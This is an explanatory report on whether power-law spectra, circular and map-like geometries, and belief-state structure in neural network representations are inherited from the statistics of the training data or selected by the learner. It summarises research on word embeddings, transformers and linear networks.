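# Whether regularities in neural network representations come from the data or from learning

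## What is being explained, and what inheritance and creation would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, most of them weights in matrices. Training changes the weights step by step so that the network's outputs come closer to the right answers on a collection of examples. Between input and output, the network computes vectors of numbers called activations. The representation of an input is the vector of activations that the network produces for it. The representation of a word can also be the embedding vector that the network stores for it.

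The representations and weights of neural networks show regularities, which are patterns that recur across networks of different sizes and designs although nobody programs them in. One explanation is that the training data already have the pattern and the network copies it. Another is that the pattern comes from the learner, meaning everything other than the data: the architecture, the objective that training minimizes, the optimizer that updates the weights, the random initialization and the length of training. A network might also take up a pattern from its data that training then alters.

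### The regularities

To measure how a language model's representations vary, researchers feed it several thousand texts and record the vector at the last token of each (a token is a word or a piece of one). They subtract the mean and stack the M vectors as the rows of a matrix H. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix HᵀH/M are the principal directions in which the representations vary, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The eigenspectrum is the list of eigenvalues in decreasing order. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed it for two open families of language models, OLMo and Pythia. They found that the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank, with a few directions accounting for much of the variance and the rest spread over many others.

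The spectra of weight matrices also have long tails. The preprint *Diffract* (2026) examines language models whose attention weights start with the spectra that random matrix theory predicts for random entries. By 20 billion tokens of training, these spectra have developed a power-law tail.

Other regularities concern meaning. In a linear representation, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) recover the latitude and longitude of cities this way in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, and in the same models the months of the year lie on a circle. A hierarchy would appear as groups within groups. For example, the vectors for "sparrow" and "owl" would be close together, both some way from "trout", and all three far from "hammer".

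The origin of such patterns matters to interpretability research, which looks for the internal mechanisms behind a trained network's behavior. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a preprint that surveys the field, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count linear representation among the core, often implicit assumptions of interpretability research. Suppose a researcher finds a set of directions in a language model. If they come from the statistics of text, she can expect them in a model trained on similar text with a different optimizer, but has no reason to expect them in a model of protein sequences. If they come from the optimizer, she can expect them in a protein model trained with the same optimizer, but has no reason to expect them in a text model trained with a different one. Such comparisons are complicated because whether two networks appear to have similar representations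 depends heavily on the measure of similarity, as Simon and colleagues note.

### Two conventions for exponents

Papers on activations usually report how fast the eigenvalues fall with rank. The k-th largest eigenvalue is λ = A·k^(−a), where A is a constant and a is the rank exponent. Papers on weights usually draw a histogram of the eigenvalues and fit its tail as λ^(−ν), where ν is the density exponent.

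These are two descriptions of one spectrum. Solving the rank formula for k gives the number of eigenvalues larger than λ, namely (λ/A)^(−1/a). The height of the histogram is the rate at which this count changes with λ, which is proportional to λ^(−1−1/a). Therefore

ν = 1 + 1/a.

*Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) derives the same relation in the limit of very many eigenvalues. A rank exponent of 1 corresponds to a density exponent of 2, and a rank exponent of 0.5 to a density exponent of 3. A spectrum that falls faster with rank therefore has a larger rank exponent *a* but a smaller density exponent ν.

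Exponents from different papers are easy to compare incorrectly. *SETOL* (2025), a preprint on weight matrices, places the boundary between optimal generalization and overfitting at a density exponent near 2. This is equivalent to a rank exponent near 1, the value that Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, cite from recordings of mouse visual cortex. But the *SETOL* exponent describes weights and the cortical one describes activity, so the match is not evidence of a common cause. Some papers also fit the singular values of a weight matrix W rather than the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Singular values are the square roots of those eigenvalues, so fitting them halves the rank exponent and changes a density exponent of 2 to 3.

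A long tail is also not always a power law. In the mouse recordings used in *Quasi-universal scaling*, a statistical comparison could not rule out a lognormal distribution of eigenvalues in any of 16 brain regions.

### Regularities as a function of data and learner

Data also have long tails. The best-known example is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the k-th most common word in a large body of text is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first. Simon and colleagues note that the law holds over many natural and artificial languages, and that many images and sounds have power-law spectra. Since both data and network representations have long tails, the obvious first guess is that the tails in the representations are copied from the data.

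A formula helps to state the alternatives. Write R for a measured regularity, such as an exponent, D for the data and L for the learner:

R = F(D, L).

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. D is the data, and L is the other three.

- Strict inheritance means F(D, L) = s(D), where s is a statistic that anyone could compute from the data without training a network. Changing the learner has no effect.
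- Strict creation means F(D, L) = h(L). Changing the data has no effect.
- Reshaping means that R starts from a statistic s(D) and training moves it to a value that depends on both D and L.

Strict forms of inheritance and creation are rare, and they hold at best over some range of learners and data, since a learning rate of zero would be a counterexample to almost any claim of inheritance. In ordinary use, a regularity is inherited if it matches a statistic of the data and changes with that statistic while the learner stays fixed. It is created if the data do not contain or do not determine it, and it changes with the learner while the data stay fixed. The preprint *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) comes close to the strict form of inheritance. It proves that when the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words have a symmetry, the symmetry determines the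 form of the learned embeddings. Its general conclusion is more guarded, stating that the geometry of representations is "often" a consequence of such symmetry.

Two properties of learners matter throughout this report. The first is implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, if one straight line can separate two groups of points, infinitely many can. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard objective for classification, converges in direction to the line with the widest margin on either side. The tendency toward wide margins comes from the learner, although the points determine where the widest-margin line runs.

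The other is how far the representation moves during training. In the lazy regime it barely leaves its initial state, while in the feature-learning regime it changes substantially. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a small network of 200 hidden neurons to imitate another network with three. They train it twice, changing only a multiplier on the output. With a multiplier of 30, tiny changes in the weights change the output enough to reduce the loss, so the weights hardly move. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights have to grow, and they cluster around the directions that the imitated network uses.

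The regime can decide which of the three descriptions is right. In a preprint, Nakamuta and Teramae solve a two-layer linear network exactly. The variance of its inputs falls with rank exponent α, and the strength of the relation it has to learn falls with exponent β. In the lazy regime, the representation keeps the exponent α, which is inheritance. In the feature-learning regime, on the same data, the exponent over the leading directions rises toward 3α + β and then falls to α + β or α + β/2. With α and β both equal to 1, it would go from 1 toward 4 and end at 2 or 1.5.

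### Four tests

Since F has two arguments, experiments can vary one and hold the other, or take one away:

1. Change the data and keep the learner.
2. Keep the data and change the learner.
3. Do not train, and measure the network at initialization.
4. Train on data without the structure in question.

Changing the data tests inheritance only if the experimenter changes the relevant statistic. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months co-occur, the circle of months survived at moderate embedding dimension, which could be mistaken for evidence against inheritance. They attribute its survival to the many other words whose use varies with the season.

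In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) base an argument on changing the learner. If correlations in the data alone caused heavy-tailed spectra, different architectures trained on the same dataset should show similar power laws, but according to earlier measurements they cite, the power laws are not similar. This is evidence only against strict inheritance, and their own model still includes correlations in the data as one of three factors.

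An untrained network shows which regularities are present before learning. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), a preprint, proves that random, untrained features inherit the power-law exponent of the input covariance. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026), also a preprint, instead reports an exponent that changes with training. Logits, the scores a language model assigns to each possible next token, follow a power law when sorted in decreasing order, with an exponent of about 0.20 in two untrained Pythia models and about 1.6 after training. The straight-line fit on logarithmic axes was already excellent before training, so a good fit alone does not show that a network has learned anything.

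It is easy to conclude too much from either result of the no-training test. A pattern found in an untrained network may come from the learner, through its architecture or initialization, or from inputs whose structure survives random weights. The absence of a pattern does not refute inheritance, because the network may acquire the data's structure only through training. For example, a table of random word vectors contains nothing about months until training encodes the statistics of the text in it.

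Training on data without a given structure tests whether that structure is necessary for the regularity, while changing the structure by degrees would test whether the regularity changes with it. Li and colleagues built a simplified model in which the representation first spreads over more dimensions and then contracts onto fewer, and the contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent. By contrast, Nakamuta and Teramae recount a well-known result from neuroscience in which activity in mouse visual cortex keeps its power-law spectrum even when the animals see whitened images, from which the experimenters have removed the spatial correlations.

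### Copying, dependence and independence

Debates about inheritance often run together three relations between a regularity and a data statistic.

A regularity may copy the statistic. For example, when the inputs have a steeper spectrum, so do the random features just described.

A regularity may depend on a statistic of the data without resembling it. The contraction in the model of Li and colleagues requires unequal token frequencies, but the frequencies themselves have no phases of expansion and contraction. It also requires fewer dimensions than tokens, and the cross-entropy objective, which penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the actual next token. With squared error instead, the representation only expanded and then levelled off. By the definitions above, the contraction is created, because the data do not contain it and it changes with the learner, but it is not strictly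 created, because equalizing the token frequencies removes it.

The regularity may also be independent of the statistic. For example, the initial spectra in *Diffract* cannot reflect the data because the weights are random and untrained.

A resemblance between a regularity in the data and one in the network is weak evidence that the network copied it. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a preprint on how loss falls during training, constructs counterexamples in both directions. Its model learns many independent directions, each at a speed set by the input variance along it. If the variances follow an exact power law but the target has exponentially little weight in the slow directions, part of the learning curve falls faster than any power of time. Conversely, suppose the variance of direction j is e^(−j) and its share of the error is proportional to e^(−τj), with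 τ a positive constant. By time t the model has learned the directions up to about j = ln t, so the remaining error is about e^(−τ ln t) = t^(−τ), a power law produced by two exponentials. These examples concern learning curves, but the same caution applies equally to spectra.

Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty. *Quasi-universal scaling* describes an earlier model in which unconnected neurons, driven by shared hidden inputs, reproduce scaling roughly like that of real recordings. It then obtains similar exponents from a randomly connected network close to instability, without structured input, so the exponents alone are not enough to distinguish the two models.

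### Where the terms are unclear

"Data" has at least three meanings: the raw inputs, the relation between inputs and targets, or the hidden process that generates both. In Nakamuta and Teramae's network, α describes the inputs and β describes the relation to be learned. Training added β to the spectrum if only the inputs count as data, but β was already in the data if the targets count too. Under either definition, the learner also matters, because the relative scale of the two layers at initialization helps determine whether the exponent settles at α + β or α + β/2.

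Deleting sentences about months changes the text, but seasons still influence what people write. A regularity inherited from a hidden process like this can therefore survive the loss of a particular surface statistic. The claim that a regularity was inherited this way is also harder to refute, because a defender can always propose another hidden variable. The claim has content only if independent evidence identifies the variable.

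The objective is hard to assign to either the data or the learner. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities equal the true probabilities of the next token given the preceding text. The data completely determine those probabilities, so the best possible next-token predictor is a property of the data. But someone chose next-token prediction as the objective, and a network trained on the same text to fill in deleted words has a different optimum. The objective therefore belongs to L, and a pattern common to all good next-token predictors may look inherited until someone compares them with models trained on another objective.

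Different representations can give the same perfect predictions. Suppose the last step of a network multiplies the representation h by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix A, a network with representation Ah and final matrix WA⁻¹ gives exactly the same outputs. If h has covariance matrix Σ, then Ah has covariance matrix AΣAᵀ, which can have a quite different eigenspectrum. A can also stretch a circle in the representation into an ellipse. To argue for inheritance, one has to explain why training arrives at the representation whose geometry matches the data.

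## The case that geometry is inherited from the statistics of text

The evidence for inheritance is strongest for word embeddings, because researchers can calculate much of the trained result from word counts without training a network. A word-embedding model stores one vector per word and learns only from which words occur near each other. In word2vec, the best-known model of this kind, training adjusts the vectors so that words that often occur together have large inner products and randomly paired words have small ones. (The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so it is large when both are long and point the same way.)

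### What a word-embedding model learns

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which statistics of the text end up in the vectors. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j co-occur within a short window of text, and P_i the frequency of word i. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The matrix M* holds the relative departure from this baseline:

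M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j).

The entry is 1 for two words that co-occur three times as often as expected by chance, 0 for two that co-occur exactly as often as expected, and −2 for two that never co-occur. For modest departures from chance, the entry is close to the pointwise mutual information (PMI), log(P_ij / (P_i·P_j)), which is 1.10 in the first case. For words that never co-occur, PMI goes to minus infinity.

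Each eigenvector of M* assigns a number to every word in the vocabulary. Write φ_k(i) for the number that the k-th eigenvector assigns to word i, and λ_k for the k-th largest eigenvalue. The trained embedding of word i in d dimensions is then

w_i = (√λ_1·φ_1(i), √λ_2·φ_2(i), …, √λ_d·φ_d(i)),

up to a rotation of the whole set of vectors. The principal components of the embeddings are therefore the top eigenmodes (eigenvectors with their eigenvalues) of a matrix that anyone can compute from a text. This comes close to strict inheritance.

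The derivation replaces the word2vec loss with its Taylor expansion for small weights. If training also weights word pairs suitably, the loss becomes, up to constants, the squared difference between M* and the matrix of inner products of the embeddings. The best approximation with d dimensions keeps the top d eigenmodes of M*. Gradient descent from small initial weights learns these modes one after another, and the variance along mode k rises in an S-shaped curve to λ_k. This takes time roughly proportional to 1/λ_k, so the strongest modes come first, and stopping early has the same effect as choosing a smaller d.

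Two of the assumptions, the expansion of the loss and the weighting of word pairs, change the word2vec algorithm. To check whether the changes matter, the researchers trained models on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. Word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 65.1% for the simplified model and 66.3% for embeddings calculated directly from M*. In both word2vec and the simplified model, the first three principal components corresponded to biography, government and geography.

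The learner still affects which statistic the embeddings inherit. With unlimited dimensions, word2vec's objective would lead to the PMI matrix. But embeddings calculated from the top modes of PMI completed only 8.4% of the analogies, because a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity to match the huge negative entries of rare word pairs. Replacing the negative entries with zero raised the score to 50.6%, still well below the score for M*. The text determines both matrices, but M* describes the trained vectors better because it accounts for the limited dimension and the path of gradient descent.

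### Why the months form a circle

M* usually has to be diagonalized by computer, which gives the right embeddings but does not explain their shape. Karkada and colleagues (2026) explain the shape for families of words that have a position in time or space. They assume translation symmetry, which means that the rate at which two such words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. For example, January and March would have the same entry in M* as June and August. In Wikipedia, the entries for months follow this rule closely and fall off roughly exponentially with the interval. The entries pairing a month with itself are exceptions, but adding a constant to the whole diagonal does not change the eigenvectors.

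Under this assumption, the 12-by-12 block of M* for the months is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Let C(s) be the entry for two months s places apart. Going forward or back is equivalent, so C(s) = C(−s). Now multiply the block by a wave that completes n cycles a year and has the value cos(2πnm/12) in month m. The result for month m is

Σ_s C(s)·cos(2πn(m + s)/12).

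Expanding the cosine of the sum gives one part with cos(2πns/12) and one with sin(2πns/12). The sine part cancels, because each positive interval has a matching negative one. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λ_n = Σ_s C(s)·cos(2πns/12).

The cosine wave with n cycles is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the sine wave with n cycles, with the same eigenvalue. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two coordinates of month m are then proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), so the months are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order.

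The result also bears on a network's ability to stretch its representation without changing its outputs. If each word has only one vector, the inner products fix the geometry up to rotation, so the circle has to be round. The original word2vec gives each word a second vector for its role as context, and the context vectors can undo any invertible stretching of the word vectors. To exclude the stretched solutions, Karkada and colleagues start the two sets of vectors as rotated copies of each other, and gradient descent keeps them balanced throughout training. In this version, the order of the months comes from the text, but the roundness of the circle also depends on how the vectors are initialized and trained.

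### Ripples, open curves and map coordinates

A circle uses only the slowest pair of waves. The remaining components contain waves that complete two, three or more cycles a year, and their size depends on how quickly the association between months fades. Suppose it fades exponentially, as exp(−distance/σ), and measure distance so that the whole year has length 2. For a large number of equally spaced dates, the squared amplitude of the wave with n cycles is

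a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

With σ = 0.5, the association fades by a factor of about 2.7 every three months. The formula becomes 1/(1 + π²n²/4), which gives about 0.288 for n = 1, 0.092 for n = 2 and 0.043 for n = 3. The exact formula for twelve points gives slightly larger values of 0.298, 0.102 and 0.054. The twice-yearly wave has about a third of the variance of the yearly one. A flat plot of the top two components doesn't show it, but in three dimensions it makes the loop rise and fall twice, like the rim of a saddle. Interpretability researchers had described such "ripples" in language models before anyone had derived them. In this theory they are higher harmonics of the yearly wave.

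For large n, the squared amplitude falls as 1/n², so a family of words like this has an eigenspectrum with a power-law tail of rank exponent 2. The tail depends on the co-occurrences in the text, even though these fade exponentially. It does not come from Zipf's law, because M* measures co-occurrence relative to what the word frequencies alone would produce.

Unlike months, years do not form a cycle. The matrix depends on distance in the same way, but it has a first and a last year, so the waves must satisfy conditions at both ends. Their frequencies are no longer whole-number multiples of the lowest one. With σ = 0.5, the formulas give about 2.29 and 3.47 for the first two, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2. The first component rises across most of the period, and the second has one sign in the middle and the opposite sign toward both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an open horseshoe,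 and the higher components add ripples to it.

Any two components should also trace a Lissajous curve, the figure produced by plotting one sine wave against another. Embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 trained on Wikipedia follow the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. The many articles about the wars break the symmetry because the war years do not co-occur with other years in the usual way. The kinks are good evidence that the geometry is inherited from the text, since a learner's general tendency toward smooth curves would not produce them at those dates.

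The waves also explain why a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to known answers, can read off a date or a location. A straight line across an interval can be written as a sum of sine waves, so a probe can rebuild the coordinate from the components of the embedding. The error comes from the fast waves that are left out. In the idealized periodic case with many points, the share of the coordinate's variance that remains unexplained after R frequencies is

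1 − (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/R²).

The predicted error is 39% with one frequency, 17% with three and 6% with ten. It falls in inverse proportion to the number of components for a timeline, but more slowly for a map, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, because a map has two dimensions. To test this for timelines, Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years of the 20th and early 21st centuries and tested them on 60 others, repeating this 100 times. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate.

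### How well the predictions match trained models

The word embeddings in these comparisons come from 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The language model is Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. For both, Karkada and colleagues estimate σ from the word counts, calculate the expected curves and plot them beside the actual representations. In both, the months form a loop and the years form an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary slowly across the map in word embeddings, in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a related model that turns whole texts into vectors.

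The comparison relies mainly on side-by-side plots, so it is stronger evidence for the predicted shapes than for their exact sizes. The theory gets the frequencies and relative amplitudes of the waves about right, but usually not their absolute scale. One reason is that M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while the simplified model that produces the curves has none. For the states, the researchers chose the two parameters of the theoretical matrix by eye, though they report that the predicted patterns are not sensitive to the choice.

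Some departures have identifiable causes. The word "may" is also a verb, which pulls its embedding away from those of the other months, and the researchers left it out when they calculated the principal components of the embeddings. These embeddings are the same in every context, but in Gemma the prompt "The month of the year is" makes the meaning clear, and the representation of May moves toward its place on the circle from layer to layer.

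Other departures come from the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Gemma's tokenizer separates digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations despite being a century apart. The strongest component of Gemma's representations of the states separates two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and the researchers omitted it from their maps. These patterns come from the learner and exist alongside the geography inherited from text.

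The evidence for language models is also of a different kind from that for word embeddings, where the geometry can be derived from the training objective. Gemma's representations resemble the predicted curves, but the researchers did not retrain Gemma on altered text to see whether the curves would change. The resemblance is more informative than a match between two exponents, since one estimated parameter yields a whole series of waves. Karkada and colleagues also point to earlier findings that transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models, learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones. Later learning might then build on a geometry that pairwise statistics had already set.

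Another way to close the gap is to derive the geometry for next-token prediction itself. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) does this in a simplified model whose context and word vectors can take any value. Concepts again emerge as principal components of a matrix of training statistics. This matrix differs from PMI and is built from which tokens can follow which contexts. The objective still matters, because the model learns the components at different speeds with an ordinary squared loss but simultaneously with a suitable weighting.

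### Removing the co-occurrences of the months

The months still form a circle when their co-occurrences with one another are removed, because other words also vary with the season. In the Wikipedia matrix of 25,000 words, Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence probability of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which sets all 144 entries of the month block to zero. Although the abstract describes removing sentences, this experiment edits the matrix and leaves the text's other statistics unchanged. The researchers then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months appeared around the circle in the correct order, and the inner products of their embeddings closely resembled the deleted co-occurrences.

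Seasonal words include "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues turn this variation into a model with a latent variable, a quantity that does not appear in the text but influences what does. Each word i has a seasonal center t_i, and its probability at time of year t is

P(i | t) = P_i·(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over t gives a co-occurrence probability of P_i·P_j·(1 + K(t_i − t_j)), where K measures how much the two seasonal curves overlap. Translation symmetry now follows from the model and need not be assumed. It also covers every seasonal word, so the months are only twelve points on a much larger circle.

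The circle survives the deletion because many words besides the months depend on the season. If N words do, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to N. The number of entries deleted for the twelve months stays fixed as N grows. Standard results on perturbed matrices then guarantee that the leading eigenvectors hardly change when N is large enough. The Wikipedia experiment deleted 144 of 625 million entries.

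A smaller experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researchers used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal helper words, again with no information about which months co-occur. The months still formed a circle in the embeddings. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were in no clear order. As the number of helper words increased, the reconstruction error fell roughly as one over the square root of that number, and it fell faster for seasonal words than for random ones.

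This is the independent evidence that a claim about a hidden variable needs, though the way the researchers chose the words weakens it somewhat. They found the most seasonal words in the vocabulary by measuring how closely each word's embedding was related to those of the months. This favored words that carry information about the months, so success with them is less surprising than it would be with words chosen from, say, weather records. The failure of the number words still shows that factorizing a matrix does not produce a calendar when the other words carry no information about the months.

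The experiment also shows that the learner contributes to the geometry. In the idealized theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as there are words reproduces every entry of the matrix, including the zeros that replaced the month block. The inner products between months would then contain no information about how the months are related. An embedding of dimension 1,000 cannot reproduce the matrix for 25,000 words exactly. It keeps the strongest patterns, including seasonality, and these fill in the missing entries. Recovering the circle from the edited matrix therefore requires compression, although the seasonal words determine what is recovered. With the same data, changing the embedding dimension could make the circle appear or disappear.

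Compression matters less for the unedited text, because the month block also has the circular structure at full dimension. It can still help by discarding noise. In the maps of US states, low-dimensional word embeddings matched the geography more closely than the larger models did.

Researchers have used hidden variables to explain word embeddings for about a decade. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) treats text as the output of a random walk through a hidden space of topics to explain why a few hundred dimensions are enough to approximate the PMI matrix. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption, common in such models, that the hidden space looks the same in every direction. Under that assumption, the PMI matrix would have a set of identical eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues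 measured in real text are widely spread.

Their own model gives each word a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and lets each attribute affect co-occurrence independently. The co-occurrence probabilities are then products with one factor per attribute, so their logarithms are sums. Each attribute therefore adds a fixed vector to a word's embedding, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals exactly "queen". The wider question of why larger networks encode concepts as directions also involves gradient descent, and hierarchies of concepts need a further model.

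### Hidden processes that word pairs do not reveal

Pairwise counts leave out most of what a language model can learn, including word order and the way a word's meaning can depend on several others at once. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) extended the argument for inheritance to this kind of structure by training small transformers on artificial data whose hidden source they knew.

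The source is a hidden Markov process, a machine that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. Someone who knows the rules but starts reading at an unknown point has to infer the current state from the tokens. The probabilities that such an observer assigns to the states are called a belief state. If η is the belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) contains the probability of emitting token x together with each possible move, then Bayes' rule gives the new belief after token x:

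η′ = η·T(x) / (η·T(x)·1),

where the 1 stands for a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In the example, the observer begins with a probability of 1/3 for each of the three positions. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1, in which case a random bit comes next, or a random bit that happened to be 1, in which case the fixed 0 comes next. The first possibility is twice as likely, so the observer now assigns a probability of 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second token is also 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random bit, and the observer is certain that a 0 follows.

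Every sequence of tokens leads to some belief, which is a point in a geometric figure. With three hidden states, the figure is a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues predict that a transformer trained to predict the next token will contain the same arrangement of points in its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results. For a process called Mess3, with three states and three tokens, the arrangement is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, so a chance resemblance is unlikely.

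To test the prediction, the researchers recorded the 64-dimensional activations for all input sequences and used linear regression to map them to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane of the final layer. A regression can sometimes find a desired pattern in high-dimensional noise, so they added controls. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle. The fractal was also absent early in training and became sharper as the network's predictions improved, so the architecture and initialization alone do not produce it.

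The theory of word pairs cannot explain the result for a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Any two tokens are statistically independent, so pairwise co-occurrences contain no structure that could produce a geometry. Yet the process has 36 distinct belief states, and the transformer represented their arrangement. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched distances between the next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31), so the network represented distinctions between states that do not affect the next token.

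The first example shows why such distinctions are useful. An observer who has read nothing and one who has read 1 and then 0 both give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. But if the next token is 0, only the second observer is certain that a 1 follows. A network that represented the two situations identically would predict worse one step later.

In these experiments, changing the data changes the geometry as predicted, which must happen if the geometry is inherited from the data. The network inherits a property of the whole distribution of sequences, not the layout of one particular hidden Markov process, because infinitely many such processes can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues therefore expect the geometry to be that of the smallest process that generates them.

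Later work has examined how much the result depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single internal state, also contain the belief geometry in linear form. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines the intermediate steps in transformers. It treats attention, which moves information between positions, as moving information within the space of beliefs, and uses this to predict the activations before the final geometry is complete. This would mean that different architectures reach the same final geometry through intermediate steps that depend on the learner. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint from the same line of research, *Transformers learn factored representations*, to support their view that representational geometry is largely independent of task and architecture.

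The original tests used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, the space of beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could represent it only in compressed form. Nobody can yet calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so the same regression test can't be run there.

Good prediction also does not require the linear form. In the process with two random bits, the researchers found the belief geometry only when they joined the activations of all layers, not in any single layer. They also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this process perfectly, but its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly.

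## The case that learning selects among many possible representations

Good prediction does not require a linear belief geometry, so it cannot fully explain why trained transformers have one. The case for creation generalizes this point into an argument from underdetermination, meaning that the available constraints leave more than one answer open:

1. Many different internal representations compute the same function from inputs to outputs.
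2. The training data constrain only that function, because the loss compares the network's outputs with the right answers and ignores how the network arrived at them.
3. Therefore, if a representation has a regularity that the function does not require, the learner selected it.

If training selected at random among the representations that fit the data, separately trained networks would seldom develop the same one. A pattern that recurs across networks therefore suggests that they share a bias.

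### One function, many geometries

A network with two layers and no nonlinearity turns the input x into the representation h = W₁x and the output W₂h. As noted earlier, inserting an invertible matrix Q and its inverse between the layers changes the representation to Qh but leaves the output alone:

W₂Q⁻¹·QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

For example, suppose a network has to return its two input numbers unchanged, and both its weight matrices are the identity. Four inputs at the corners of a square are then represented by the corners of the same square, with equal variance in both directions. A second network could multiply the first coordinate by 10 and divide the second by 10 in its first layer, then reverse this in its second layer. Its representations form a rectangle 100 times as long as it is wide, with 10,000 times as much variance along its length as across it. Both networks give the same output for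 every input, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

Inserting Q can turn an eigenspectrum into any other with the same number of nonzero eigenvalues. But if a weighted sum of the activations recovers a concept before the change, a different weighted sum recovers it afterward. The example therefore shows that the function does not determine exponents or shapes, but it does not show that the function also leaves open whether a concept has a linear representation.

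In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for all the optimal solutions of a two-layer linear network. They found that the first layer can keep or drop input variation that is irrelevant to the task, because the second layer can cancel it. In one demonstration, the network had to learn each item's position in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that solved the task exactly but arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, so the similarities between these vectors did not reflect the hierarchy.

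Nonlinear networks can also solve the same task with different representations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same, though the exact outputs may have changed. Changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing connections, were enough to make the similarities between hidden vectors unrelated to the task.

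### Constraints that tie the representation to the task

If many representations fit equally well, a further constraint has to exclude the irregular ones. One candidate is a preference for small weights. In the example with the square, inserting Q raises the sum of the squared weights from 4 to 200.02. If Q multiplies one coordinate by q and divides the other by q, the sum is 2(q² + 1/q²), which is smallest at q = 1. The only solutions with the minimum sum are rotations and reflections of the original, which preserve the square's shape.

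Braun and colleagues analyze two constraints of this kind. One minimizes the sum of the squared weights in both layers, and the other minimizes the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared second-layer weights. Under either constraint, the training data fully determine the inner products between the representations of all inputs, and therefore the geometry up to rotation and reflection.

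The two constraints can produce different geometries from the same data. Suppose the network has to reproduce its input, which has variance v along one principal direction. The first layer multiplies this direction by a and the second by b, so ab = 1.

- Minimizing a² + b² gives a = 1, so the hidden variance is v.
- With P training examples, the other constraint minimizes Pva² + b². The minimum is at a² = 1/√(Pv), so the hidden variance is a²v = √(v/P).

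If the input variances fall as a power law in rank with exponent 1, the hidden variances fall with exponent 1 under the first constraint and 0.5 under the second. The two cases differ only in which quantity the learner keeps small, since the data and the function the network computes are the same.

Braun and colleagues also asked which practical advantages would favor representations tied to the task. Robustness to random noise in the weights favors them. When the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, it raises the expected loss in proportion to the quantity that the second constraint minimizes, so a linear network that is as robust as possible to this noise must have a task-specific geometry. Good performance on new data and robustness to input noise do not favor such representations, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

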